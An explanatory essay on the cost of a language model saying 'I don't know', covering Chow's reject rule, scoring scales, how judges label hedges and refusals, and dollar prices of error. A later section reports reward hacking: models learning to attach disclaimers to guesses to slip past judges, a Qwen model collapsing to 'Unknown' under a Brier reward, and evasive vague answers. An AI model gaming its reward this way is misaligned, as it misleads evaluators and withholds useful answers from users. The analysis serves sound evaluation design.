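# Pricing "I don't know": the cost of abstention when a language model writes its own refusals

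## The fixed rejection cost and why generated refusals do not fit it

Language models sometimes give false answers to factual questions. In 2025 Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. The researchers' paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), treats such plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, as a special case of the errors language models make.

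A model can also abstain, which means it declines to give the requested answer because it does not know the answer or is not sure enough. An abstention is also called a refusal. In work on language models, "refusal" often means turning down a harmful request, but here it means declining for lack of knowledge or certainty.

Abstaining has a cost because the person who asked must then search the web, call an expert or go without an answer. This next step, the fallback, takes time or money or leaves the need unmet. If abstaining cost nothing, a model should abstain whenever there was any doubt, and if it cost as much as a mistake, the model should always guess. Between those extremes, the right policy depends on how the two costs compare. Engineers worked out the theory of that comparison decades before anyone built a language model.

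### A classifier that may decline

The theory began with *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957), which treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow's machine could name a character or reject it. In current terms, the machine is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, and the extra output is the reject option.

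To decide when a classifier should reject an input, Chow needed weights for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. Highleyman (1962) gives the simplest version, in which all errors cost the same, all rejections cost the same smaller amount, and correct readings cost nothing.

Set the cost of an error at 1. The rejection cost, written c, is then a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the classifier's best guess is right. The two options compare as follows:

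- Answering has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.
- Declining has a loss of c, so answering is better when 1 − p < c, that is, when p > 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, for which later authors usually cite another of his papers, from 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for any number of categories: decline if the largest category probability is at most 1 − c, and otherwise name the most probable category. The same comparison works for a stream of inputs, because the total loss has one term per input and the decision on one input doesn't affect the other terms. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, therefore derives the rule by minimising the loss one input at a time.

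If c = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.9, answering has an expected loss of 0.1, half the loss from declining. At p = 0.7, answering has an expected loss of 0.3, so declining is better.

Suppose a classifier faces a hundred questions, and its best guess has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them, 70% on 25 and 30% on 15. If it answers everything, it makes 21 errors on average, for a loss of 21. If it follows Chow's rule with c = 0.2, it answers only the 60 easiest questions, makes 3 errors on average and declines the other 40 at 0.2 each, for a loss of 11. Declining all hundred would give a loss of 20, slightly less than answering them all.

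Charoenphakdee and colleagues, like most of the literature, assume that c is below 0.5, so declining is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is less than even. With only two categories, this restriction excludes no useful values of c, because the likelier category always has a probability of at least 0.5 and with a higher c the model would never decline. For language models the whole range of c matters, because the best guess at an open question can have a much lower chance of being right. If a model's best guess at a dissertation title has a 30% chance of being right, the model should decline when c = 0.6 and offer the guess when c = 0.8.

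The costs don't have to start on a scale from 0 to 1. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general ratio, which is the extra cost of a rejection over a correct answer, divided by the extra cost of an error over a correct answer. If a correct answer takes a user 1 minute to read and use, an abstention takes 5 minutes and an error takes 21, the ratio is (5 − 1)/(21 − 1), so c is 0.2 again.

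### The same ratio on three scales

Researchers count losses for classifiers and mostly points for language models. They count points in two ways, so it helps to know how to convert between the three measures.

On the first points scale a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t, the abstention reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether open models follow scoring rules, uses this scale and takes it from Kalai and colleagues. The expected score from answering is p, so answering pays when p > t. Comparing this with Chow's rule gives

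t = 1 − c.

The other points scale gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, where L is the error penalty. Answering now has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive when p > L/(1 + L). For the threshold to fall at t,

L = t/(1 − t).

| Abstention reward t | Rejection cost c | Error penalty L | Answer when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | above zero |
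| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | above 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | above 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | above 90% |

The worked case of c = 0.2 corresponds to t = 0.8 and L = 4, which means that one error counts as much as four right answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten questions. Abstaining on all ten avoids, on average, one error and gives up nine right answers, and these balance at t = 0.9, where L = 9. The penalty rises steeply as t approaches 1, reaching L = 99 at t = 0.99.

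At the other end, t = 0 is the ordinary exam, in which only right answers score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, describes a model that guesses 10 September for a birthday it does not know. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Guessing therefore has a slightly higher expected score on every such question, and over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains. With t = 0.5, the same guess would be worth about 0.003 on average, and abstaining would be worth 0.5.

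*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* also gives a formula for how much a policy gains over always abstaining. The average gain per question is coverage × (accuracy − t), where coverage is the share of questions the model answers and accuracy is measured on those answers alone. In the batch of a hundred questions with t = 0.8, answering only the 60 easy ones gives 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.8) = 0.09, while answering all hundred gives 1 × (0.79 − 0.8) = −0.01.

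A model over-abstains when it abstains even though its chance of being right exceeds t. An abstention contains no guess to grade, so detecting over-abstention requires a forced answer, which is the answer the model gives when told not to abstain.

### When the cost varies or nobody can name it

Highleyman's single cost for every rejection is plainly too simple for many uses, and the classical literature relaxed it in two directions.

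One way to relax the fixed cost is to let it depend on the input. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) writes the cost as c(x), where x is the input. Chow's rule is then to answer when p > 1 − c(x), so the threshold varies with the input. A question about a drug dose might have c(x) = 0.05 on a hospital ward, where a wrong dose is dangerous and a pharmacist is nearby. The same question might have c(x) = 0.3 on a remote expedition, where no one else can help. Someone must still specify c, and x must contain everything that affects the cost. If the question doesn't mention the setting, c(x) is the same in both cases. For any given input, every way of declining also still has the same cost.

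When no one can supply a cost, an operator can fix a quantity that is easier to observe. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the costs of errors and rejections may come in different physical units. Guan (2019) notes in *MOBA* that costs may also change after training, and gives the example of tissue scans, where a false alarm and a missed cancer both do harm of unknown and unequal size. Chow had already proposed in 1957 to fix the rejection rate and minimise errors subject to it. Tadeusz Pietraszek's version, called bounded abstention, caps the share of inputs declined. Bounded improvement instead caps the error rate among the answers given and maximises the number of answers.

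Franc and colleagues proved that these formulations all lead to the same kind of policy as setting an explicit cost for abstention. The classifier answers when an input's risk of error is below some threshold, declines when it is above, and may choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold.

Suppose the helpdesk can take over only 20 of the hundred questions. The classifier should decline the 15 questions it has a 30% chance of answering correctly, plus 5 chosen at random from those with a 70% chance. It then makes an average of 9 errors in 80 answers. The cutoff is now at p = 0.7, where Chow's rule would put it if c were 0.3. The limit of 20 therefore implies a rejection cost of 0.3, even if nobody thought of it that way. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for such "equivalent" costs for two categories.

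Suppose instead that the operator wants no more than 10% of answers to be wrong. The classifier can answer the 60 easy questions and 15 of those it has a 70% chance of getting right, for 7.5 expected errors in 75 answers. Each of those 15 answers has a 30% chance of error, three times the limit, but the easy questions bring the average down to 10%. More generally, in the analysis by Franc and colleagues, the risk at which the classifier starts to decline is never lower than the target for the average. A user told "at most 10% wrong" therefore can't assume that each answer has at most a 10% chance of error.

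The ceilings also rest on assumptions. A threshold that yields 20 abstentions per hundred questions does so only while the mix of questions stays the same. Pietraszek's model, as Guan notes, still requires the relative cost of the two kinds of error. It also treats all abstentions as equal, so it can abstain far more often on one category than on another. Guan and colleagues tested it on a data set about abalone with 335 examples in the rarer category and 3,842 in the more common one, weighting both kinds of error equally. Under an overall ceiling of 30%, the classifier declined 73% of the rarer category and 27% of the more common one. They proposed a separate ceiling for each category, which brought the figures to 28% and 29%.

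Cheng and colleagues hold that a cost is easier to state than a rejection rate, but Franc and colleagues, like Guan, stress how hard costs are to state. Both views can be right, depending on the workplace. A clinic with two doctors free to review cases knows what rejection rate it can handle, while a firm that pays a flat fee for each expert review can use that fee as a starting point for its cost.

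### What the probability has to be like

Chow's rule assumes p is known, but in practice it is estimated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The estimates therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that in a large set of answers given with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. If only 70% are correct and c = 0.2, the model will still answer all of those questions, with an expected loss of 0.3 each, although declining would have limited the loss to 0.2.

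This demand can be relaxed in two ways. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold p falls, not on its exact value. With c = 0.2, confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so mistaking one for the other does no harm. Franc and colleagues show that an operator who fixes the share of questions declined needs only a score that ranks inputs correctly by risk, even if it estimates probabilities poorly. But calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence does not help in choosing which questions to decline.

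### When the refusal is text

In all these versions, declining is a separate act from predicting. In Soen's notation, a function h produces predictions, and another function, r, takes the same input and returns 1 or 0. When r returns 1, the system emits a special rejection token that belongs to none of the categories. The token has no content and a cost of c, and a designer can change r without changing h.

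An ordinary language model has no r. It assigns a probability to each string it might produce, and some of those strings are refusals. "I don't know" is one, "I'm not certain enough to say" is another, and nobody could list the rest. The probability of abstaining is the sum over all of them, just as the probability of naming 2001 is spread over "2001", "In 2001" and every longer sentence with that content. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions that these models commonly give every string a positive probability. When a program samples replies from such a distribution, the same question can get an answer on one run and an abstention on the next. This can happen at any level of confidence, whereas the optimal classifier of Franc and colleagues chooses randomly only at the threshold.

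Since there is no token to count, someone has to decide which strings are abstentions, and researchers often leave this to a second language model, the judge. The judge's instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) list "I don't know", "I am not sure" and "I can't answer", along with other expressions of ignorance or high uncertainty, making assumptions, and pointing out faults in the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly identical instructions but leaves out making assumptions. A reply that states an assumption and then answers could therefore incur the cost c under the first set of instructions but count as an ordinary answer under the second.

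The strings also give the reader different information. Here are four invented replies to the question about the title of Kalai's dissertation.

| Reply | What the reader gains or loses |
|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Learns only that the model has declined |
| "I don't know the title. The library of the university that awarded the degree should have a record of it." | Gains a place to look |
| "I don't know the title, but the dissertation dates from 2001." | Gains a true fact that narrows the search |
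| "I don't know the title. He submitted the dissertation in 2005." | Gains a false date that sends the search to the wrong year |

All four replies decline to give the title, so a fixed rejection cost would assign each of them the same c. Anyone looking for the dissertation would almost certainly rate them differently, because the reply with the library shortens the fallback and the reply with the right year shortens it further. The classical scheme also has no entry for a partial answer, which is less specific than the question asked for but still informative, such as "2001" when the question asks for the exact date of the dissertation. It also has no entry for a hedge, which gives an answer but marks it as uncertain, as in "I think it was 2001, but I'm not sure".

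The reply with the wrong date fits Chow's scheme least well, because it shows that a written refusal can be wrong. Chow's scheme gives declining a fixed loss of c and assumes that only an answer can be wrong. Suppose that a model's refusals contain a misleading falsehood with probability q, and that such a falsehood adds a loss of e on the scale where a wrong answer has a loss of 1. Declining then has an expected loss of c + qe, and the model should answer when 1 − p is below that. With the illustrative values c = 0.2, q = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the threshold for p falls from 0.8 to 0.75. In general, the less reliable a model's refusals are, the weaker the case for refusing, and a developer who uses a fixed c will set the threshold too high.

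The same language model also writes both the answers and the refusals. When a designer changes c for a classical rejector, the threshold moves and the predictions stay the same. With a language model, she has to change the prompt or the training, and either can alter the answers as well as the abstentions. The wording of a prompt can also affect abstention separately from the cost it states. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that mentioning the abstention reply in an instruction can by itself raise the abstention rate, so a higher rate does not show that the model has applied the threshold.

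A model that answers better does not necessarily abstain better. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a collection of data sets for testing whether models abstain when they should. On its underspecified mathematics problems, models that were more often correct also abstained better. On questions about events too recent for a model's training data, models that were more often correct abstained worse. The models compared, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the correlations may have changed since.

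A developer can put a separate rejector back. *Twin Worlds* (2026), a paper on abstention over supplied evidence, sorts existing methods into fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), uncertainty estimates and agreement among several models. If the uncertainty estimate comes from outside the generated text, the developer can apply a threshold to it, much as Chow would have, and replace the model's reply with a stock sentence. This makes declining a fixed act again, but it loses any useful information a written refusal would have contained.

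A developer who does all this still needs a value for c, and for most uses of a language model nobody has stated one. Chow could assume the weights were chosen in advance because someone had bought the reading machine for a known job. A general-purpose chatbot may answer a pub quiz question and a legal query in the same minute. A wrong answer to the quiz question loses a point, while *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions the lawyers who received a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research with invented cases. In principle c(x) allows for this difference, but a developer can seldom tell from the question alone what the person will do with the answer or how good their fallback is.

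When nobody states a cost, the scoring in tests and training sets one by default. Much of a language model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training program gives each response a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. If "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer, then t = 0 and c = 1, and any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, one of Kalai's co-authors, argues that this happens in practice. According to the published summary of his talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, he holds that the later stages of training penalise "I don't know" as heavily as errors, which destroys calibration and rewards confident guessing. He proposes scoring correct answers at +1, expressions of uncertainty at 0 and errors below zero, which is the scale with the error penalty L. The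 proposal does not specify how far below zero errors should score.

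## Deciding which responses count as abstentions

After choosing an error penalty L, a developer still has to label each response as right, wrong or an abstention before scoring a model. "I don't know" is clearly an abstention, but other replies that involve not knowing are harder to label. The replies in this table are invented.

| Form | Question | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | "I don't know." |
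| Refusal with reasons | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | "I can't say, because the tournament hasn't taken place yet." |
| Clarifying question | What is the capital of Georgia? | "Do you mean the country or the US state?" |
| Correction of a false premise | What is the capital of the Moon? | "The Moon has no capital." |
| Hedged answer | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | "I think it's Tbilisi." |
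| Answer followed by a disclaimer | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? | "Tbilisi. I may be wrong about this, so please check." |

Both refusals are abstentions because they withhold the answer for lack of knowledge. The hedged answer and the answer with a disclaimer are not, because both give the reader an answer, whether or not it is true.

Clarifying questions and corrections are harder to classify. "Do you mean the country or the US state?" withholds the answer only until the user replies. "The Moon has no capital" names no capital, yet it is the best possible reply and shows no ignorance. Such replies may deserve their own score, but researchers must first recognise them, which they do in three main ways.

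### Requiring a fixed reply

An evaluator can specify how the model should abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, adds an option "E. Unknown" to multiple-choice questions and has models abstain on true-or-false questions by ending with "Final answer: Unknown". If the model follows the instructions, a short program can read the last line and count the abstentions exactly.

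A fixed reply doesn't distinguish between reasons for abstaining, though. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* includes a prompt with worked examples for the model to imitate. In one, the question is about the capital of the Moon, and the sample response reasons that the Moon doesn't have one before answering "I don't know". The examples give the same answer to a question about the US president in 2050 and to a question about the weather that mentions no place or time. A count of these replies therefore groups together questions with false premises, questions about an unknowable future and questions with missing details.

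Offering "I don't know" as a reply also changes how often models use it. The same researchers tested six models that could search for information. When told that a question might be unanswerable and that they could reply "I don't know", the models abstained on 60.2% of unanswerable questions, up from 50.2%. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. A count made under such a prompt therefore doesn't show how often a model abstains when users don't mention abstention.

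*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* includes two follow-ups for separating the prompt's effect from real uncertainty. In one, the evaluator removes the "Unknown" option and tells the model to pick one of the four original options. In the other, the evaluator asks the model whether it gave up because the question was too hard or because the information was insufficient. The forced answer is better evidence because an evaluator can mark it right or wrong, while the model's account of its reasons may be mistaken.

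### Matching strings in free text

If the model writes freely, a program can search its replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure". This takes very little computation, and anyone can inspect the list. But the search would count "I don't know why people find this hard, it's Tbilisi" as an abstention even though it answers the question, and would miss "The Moon has no capital", which contains no listed phrase. *Over-Searching* uses a judge instead, arguing that matching words or meanings can't capture the many forms abstention takes.

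*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* builds a list of uncertainty phrases for reasoning traces, the working that some models write before they reply. The researchers collected 800 pairs of traces on school mathematics problems. One trace in each pair dealt with a complete problem and the other with the same problem stripped of its context. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart using short sequences of words. Of the 740 sequences that helped consistently, they kept 102 that express uncertainty, among them "cannot determine", "missing information" and "educated guess". Negation needed special care, because "provide enough information" often appears inside "not provide enough information".

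One of their rules halts a model when these phrases become unusually dense. It halted Qwen3-8B on 86% of problems with a key quantity removed and on 5% of intact problems. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 50% and 6%. The phrase list and the problems were the same, so the difference presumably lies in how the two models write about missing information. The researchers acknowledge that a method that reads only the trace can't detect trouble if the trace shows no sign of it.

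### Asking a language model to judge

A judge can recognise an abstention in words that nobody listed in advance, but its labels depend on its instructions. Under the wording in *AbstentionBench*, which several groups have adapted, a model has not abstained if it answers the question as written "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty". This suggests that an answer with sufficient caveats does count as an abstention. The instructions don't define how much is sufficient, so a judge could count "I think it's Tbilisi" as an abstention because of the words "I think".

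The version in *Over-Searching* is even harder to apply to hedged answers. According to its closing lines, responses that aren't abstentions answer directly, without uncertainty or caveats, so a hedged answer would count as an abstention. But according to a passage on search tools, a model that expresses uncertainty and keeps trying to answer is not abstaining. A judge could therefore classify a hedged answer either way and still be following the instructions.

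The same researchers mark answers using a second set of instructions, adapted from those for SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", and a wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged. The next table shows replies from those instructions, some shortened, to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The middle column gives the published labels. The last column is an interpretation of how the abstention instructions would label the same replies, since no such labels have been published.

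| Reply | Answer grader | Abstention judge, on a natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | Not attempted | Abstention |
| "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about." | Not attempted | Abstention |
| "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" | Correct | Abstention |
| "I think it's either Malia and Sasha. Or it could be Malia and Jackie." | Incorrect | Abstention |
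| "Barack Obama does not have any children." | Incorrect | Possibly abstention |

The last reply wrongly corrects a true premise. The abstention instructions tell the judge to count pointing out a mistaken assumption as abstaining and to disregard accuracy, so the judge could classify a confident false claim as an abstention.

The study avoids most of these clashes because it uses the grader only for answerable questions and the abstention judge only for unanswerable ones. A score with an error penalty needs all three labels on the same questions, so its designer has to decide which instructions take precedence.

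*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives its judge the correct label for whether the model should abstain. This may help with borderline replies. It could also lead the judge to count the same hedge as an abstention when the model should have abstained and as an answer when it shouldn't have, which would make the model look better at abstaining than it is.

An evaluator could also have the judge use separate labels for "unanswerable", "abstain" and "answer". This would help because "this question has no answer" is a claim about the world, while "I don't know" is a claim about the model. A model that claims nobody knows the capital of Georgia is wrong, but a judge with a single label for abstention would probably score that reply zero, the same as an honest "I don't know". Separate labels let the evaluator penalize it. They don't settle how a model should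 respond when information really is missing. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the model should state with full confidence that there isn't enough information or offer a guess with a confidence near zero.

*Over-Searching* tested how well its judge applied its instructions by having a human annotator check 100 replies from GPT-4o-mini to unanswerable questions. The annotator agreed with the judge on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge found an abstention, and in the other 6, only the annotator did. *Over-Searching* considers this bias acceptable because it doesn't systematically favour any model. The check can't establish that, since all 100 replies came from one model, and a model that hedges more would gain more from a judge that counts hedges as abstentions too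 readily. Comparing only the totals would also hide most of the disagreement, because the judge counted just 4 more abstentions than the annotator.

Three judge models agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention labels, on average. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but judges given the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

### How often a hedge marks an error

Counting hedges as abstentions would be easier to defend if models hedged mainly when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each question had a complete version and one that didn't name the person or thing it was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which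 tribe was this chief?", with the same correct answer.

The instructions were only to give accurate and concise answers, so any hedging was unprompted. Two raters sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). The researchers registered their hypotheses before anyone scored a response.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a hedge indicated a higher risk of error.

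When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise, they guessed whom or what the question was about and answered it. Those answers were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. But the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

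Sadi and colleagues use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well uncertain wording predicts error. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded less certainly than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong answer is worded less certainly than every right one.

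The study's AUROC was only 0.56, and a rough calculation with two levels, hedged and unhedged, shows why. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in about 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57, close to the published figure for three levels.

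Counting all these hedged answers as abstentions would remove a quarter of the errors and a ninth of the right answers. The error rate among the remaining answers would be 40%, down from 44%. More than a third of the reclassified answers would contain the right answer.

A hedge is also a poor substitute for a threshold. Hedged answers were right 36% of the time and unhedged ones about 60%. Withholding only the hedged answers makes sense if the abstention reward t is between those two figures. But at t = 0.25 both groups are accurate enough on average to be worth giving, and at t = 0.75, which corresponds to L = 3, neither is.

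These figures come from five non-proprietary models on one cloud service, and they depend on how the raters defined a hedge. The raters counted "likely" as qualified, so a broader definition of a hedge would catch more errors but also more right answers. The two raters, both authors of the study, had designed the scale themselves, yet their agreement on the wording was at first only 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed completely. A judge given only the word "sufficiently" as guidance may well have trouble scoring consistently too.

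### What misfiled responses do to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and an error penalty of L = 3. A model gets 500 right, abstains on 200 and gets 300 wrong. Its score per question is

(500 × 1 + 200 × 0 − 300 × 3) / 1,000 = −0.40.

Now suppose the judge files 50 of the wrong answers as abstentions because they contain a hedge. The score becomes

(500 × 1 + 250 × 0 − 250 × 3) / 1,000 = −0.25.

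The model hasn't changed, and its users still receive 300 wrong answers. For a real improvement of the same size, it would have to abstain on 50 of the questions it got wrong or correct about 38 of its errors. The 50 misclassified replies are 5% of the total, well below the 16% on which judge and annotator disagreed in *Over-Searching*. The distortion grows with the penalty, and at L = 9 the same 50 replies would add 0.45 to the score.

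A judge that treats hedged answers as abstentions will usually include some right answers, and the model loses 1 point for each. At the rates Sadi and colleagues found, 64 of every 100 hedged answers would be wrong and 36 right. With L = 3, counting them all as abstentions would save the model 192 points and lose it 36. Doing so raises the score whenever more than 1/(1 + L) of the hedged answers are wrong, which is 25% in this case. A comparison between two models can then depend on which one writes "I think" more often.

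Labelers, including people, can also make the opposite mistake and count an abstention as a wrong answer. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the raters marked as incorrect many replies that only asked for the missing information, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to—could you provide more context?" Under the rubric, these replies were abstentions. Both raters departed from it in the same way, so their agreement on correctness looked excellent, at 0.853 on the same scale.

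The researchers found the problem when they compared the labels with the rubric's categories. They then reviewed 468 replies, with help from an AI system, and relabelled 247 as abstentions. The study doesn't penalize errors, but with a penalty of L = 3, marking 247 abstentions as errors would lower the average score over its 1,420 factual responses by 0.52. A few of the 247 had been labelled "correct", so the actual drop would be somewhat smaller.

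### Learning the wording that costs least

A judge that misclassifies replies during evaluation makes the reported results less accurate. If its labels also determine the reward during training, the model can learn whatever wording its labels reward, without understanding how the judge works. The model generates many replies to each question, and some happen to include a disclaimer. If those replies receive higher rewards, training makes disclaimers more common.

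What the model learns depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. The table gives the expected reward at L = 3 for a question where the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right and for one where it has a 90% chance.

| Reply | 30% chance of being right | 90% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with a disclaimer, always filed as an abstention | 0 | 0 |
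| Answer with a disclaimer, filed as an abstention only when wrong | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the judge counts every answer with a disclaimer as an abstention, a guess with a disclaimer gets the same reward as "I don't know". Training then does not favor withholding a doubtful answer over giving it with a disclaimer, even though a false answer leaves the reader worse off than "I don't know" does.

A judge does more damage if it counts disclaimed answers as abstentions only when they are wrong. An evaluator could set this up by accident by having a grader pick out the correct answers first and sending only the rest to an abstention judge. A disclaimed guess then earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know" if it has any chance of being right, and higher than that of a plain answer if there is any doubt. As in an ordinary exam with no penalty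 for errors, the model does best by always guessing, but here it also adds a disclaimer to every guess.

A judge that makes this mistake only sometimes weakens the penalty in proportion. If it counts half of the disclaimed errors as abstentions, the average penalty for such an error falls from 3 to 1.5. Guessing with a disclaimer then scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 60%, instead of the 75% the evaluator intended.

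In experiments by Tan and colleagues, a model found a wording that avoided any penalty, through a flaw in the reward formula rather than by fooling a judge. They trained small models to give an answer together with a confidence. One formula, the Brier score, penalised only the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right that stated 60% would lose 0.24 on average. A model that replied "Unknown" with confidence 0 would lose nothing, because the reply was sure to count as wrong, which matched the stated confidence.

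Under this formula, Qwen 2.5 (3B) ended training with 0.03% accuracy on easy mathematics problems, compared with 95.4% when it was trained on correctness alone. By the last step, it could reply "Unknown" with confidence 0 instead of attempting an answer. When the researchers added a point for each correct answer, accuracy rose to 95.3%.

Doubling the confidence penalty while keeping that point produced a subtler failure. "Unknown" then earned a higher expected reward only on questions where the model had less than an even chance of being right. On a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easy ones, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% after training on correctness alone.

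The simplest defence against the disclaimer is the rule in Sadi and colleagues' rubric that a reply committing to one or more candidate answers is scored on those answers, whatever wording surrounds them. The SimpleQA-style grader closes a related loophole by marking a reply wrong if it lists the right answer among false alternatives. A model can still avoid the penalty by being vague. If asked for the capital of Georgia, it can reply "a city in the Caucasus", which tells the user a little but contains no false answer to mark wrong.

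## Setting a price from what the user does next

A developer with reliable labels for errors and abstentions must still set the error penalty L. If the model has one known use, she can calculate L from the costs of an error and an abstention in that use. The cost of an abstention depends mainly on what the user does when the model abstains.

### Prices in dollars

In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) state both costs in dollars. The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one error, and the price of abstention is what the user would pay to avoid one abstention. Each price is the amount that would leave the user indifferent. If $50 would just make up for one wrong answer, the price of error is $50. The "user" here is the organisation that deploys the model, not necessarily the person who types the question.

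Zellinger and Thomson add a price of latency, the amount the user would pay to shorten the wait by one second. The total cost of a response is the cost of running the model, plus the price of latency times the seconds taken, plus the price of error if the response is wrong or the price of abstention if the model abstains. For a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, they suggest a price of error above $100 and a price of latency of perhaps $1 a minute, equivalent to a wage of $60 an hour. For an online shop's search engine, they suggest a price of error of perhaps $1, but every extra tenth of a second is costly because slow websites drive customers away.

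If answering and abstaining take the same time and computing, Chow's rule applies, with the ratio of the two prices as the rejection cost c. The model should answer when

p > 1 − (price of abstention / price of error).

If an error costs $100 and an abstention $10, then c = 0.1, the threshold t is 0.9 and L is 9. Doubling both prices leaves all three values unchanged. If an abstention costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and abstaining never has a lower expected cost than answering.

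Ignoring the running costs is usually harmless. Zellinger and Thomson put the cost of a query at $0.01 to $0.10, even for the best reasoning models of 2025, which is negligible against a price of error of $100. In the online shop, though, a 10-cent query raises the threshold by 0.1 if the system can abstain before it runs the model.

### A price for a wrong diagnosis

To show how an organisation might find its price of error, Zellinger and Thomson estimate one for medical diagnosis. They multiply the average cost of a malpractice suit by the probability that a diagnostic error leads to a suit. That probability is hard to observe directly, so they obtain it from Bayes' theorem:

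P(suit given error) = P(error given suit) × P(suit) / P(error).

They fill in the numbers as follows:

- **Cost of a suit:** Studdert and colleagues (2006) reported a mean payout of $485,348, which Zellinger and Thomson round to $500,000.
- **P(error given suit):** Two thirds of suits arise from a genuine medical error.
- **P(suit):** Jena and colleagues (2011) put a doctor's risk of facing a claim at 7.4% a year, or about one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, a doctor makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time, so there is 1 suit per 100,000 diagnoses.
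- **P(error):** Singh and colleagues (2014) estimated that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year. Since people may have several visits a year and several diagnoses per visit, Zellinger and Thomson assume 1 error per 100 diagnoses.

The probability that an error leads to a suit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,500. Multiplying by $500,000 gives a price of error of about $333.

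Zellinger and Thomson also give the estimate as "about $1,000" and later as $100 to $1,000. Such a wide range is reasonable because the inputs are rough. For example, if only 1 diagnosis in 1,000 were wrong, the same number of lawsuits would come from a tenth as many errors, and the price would be $3,333.

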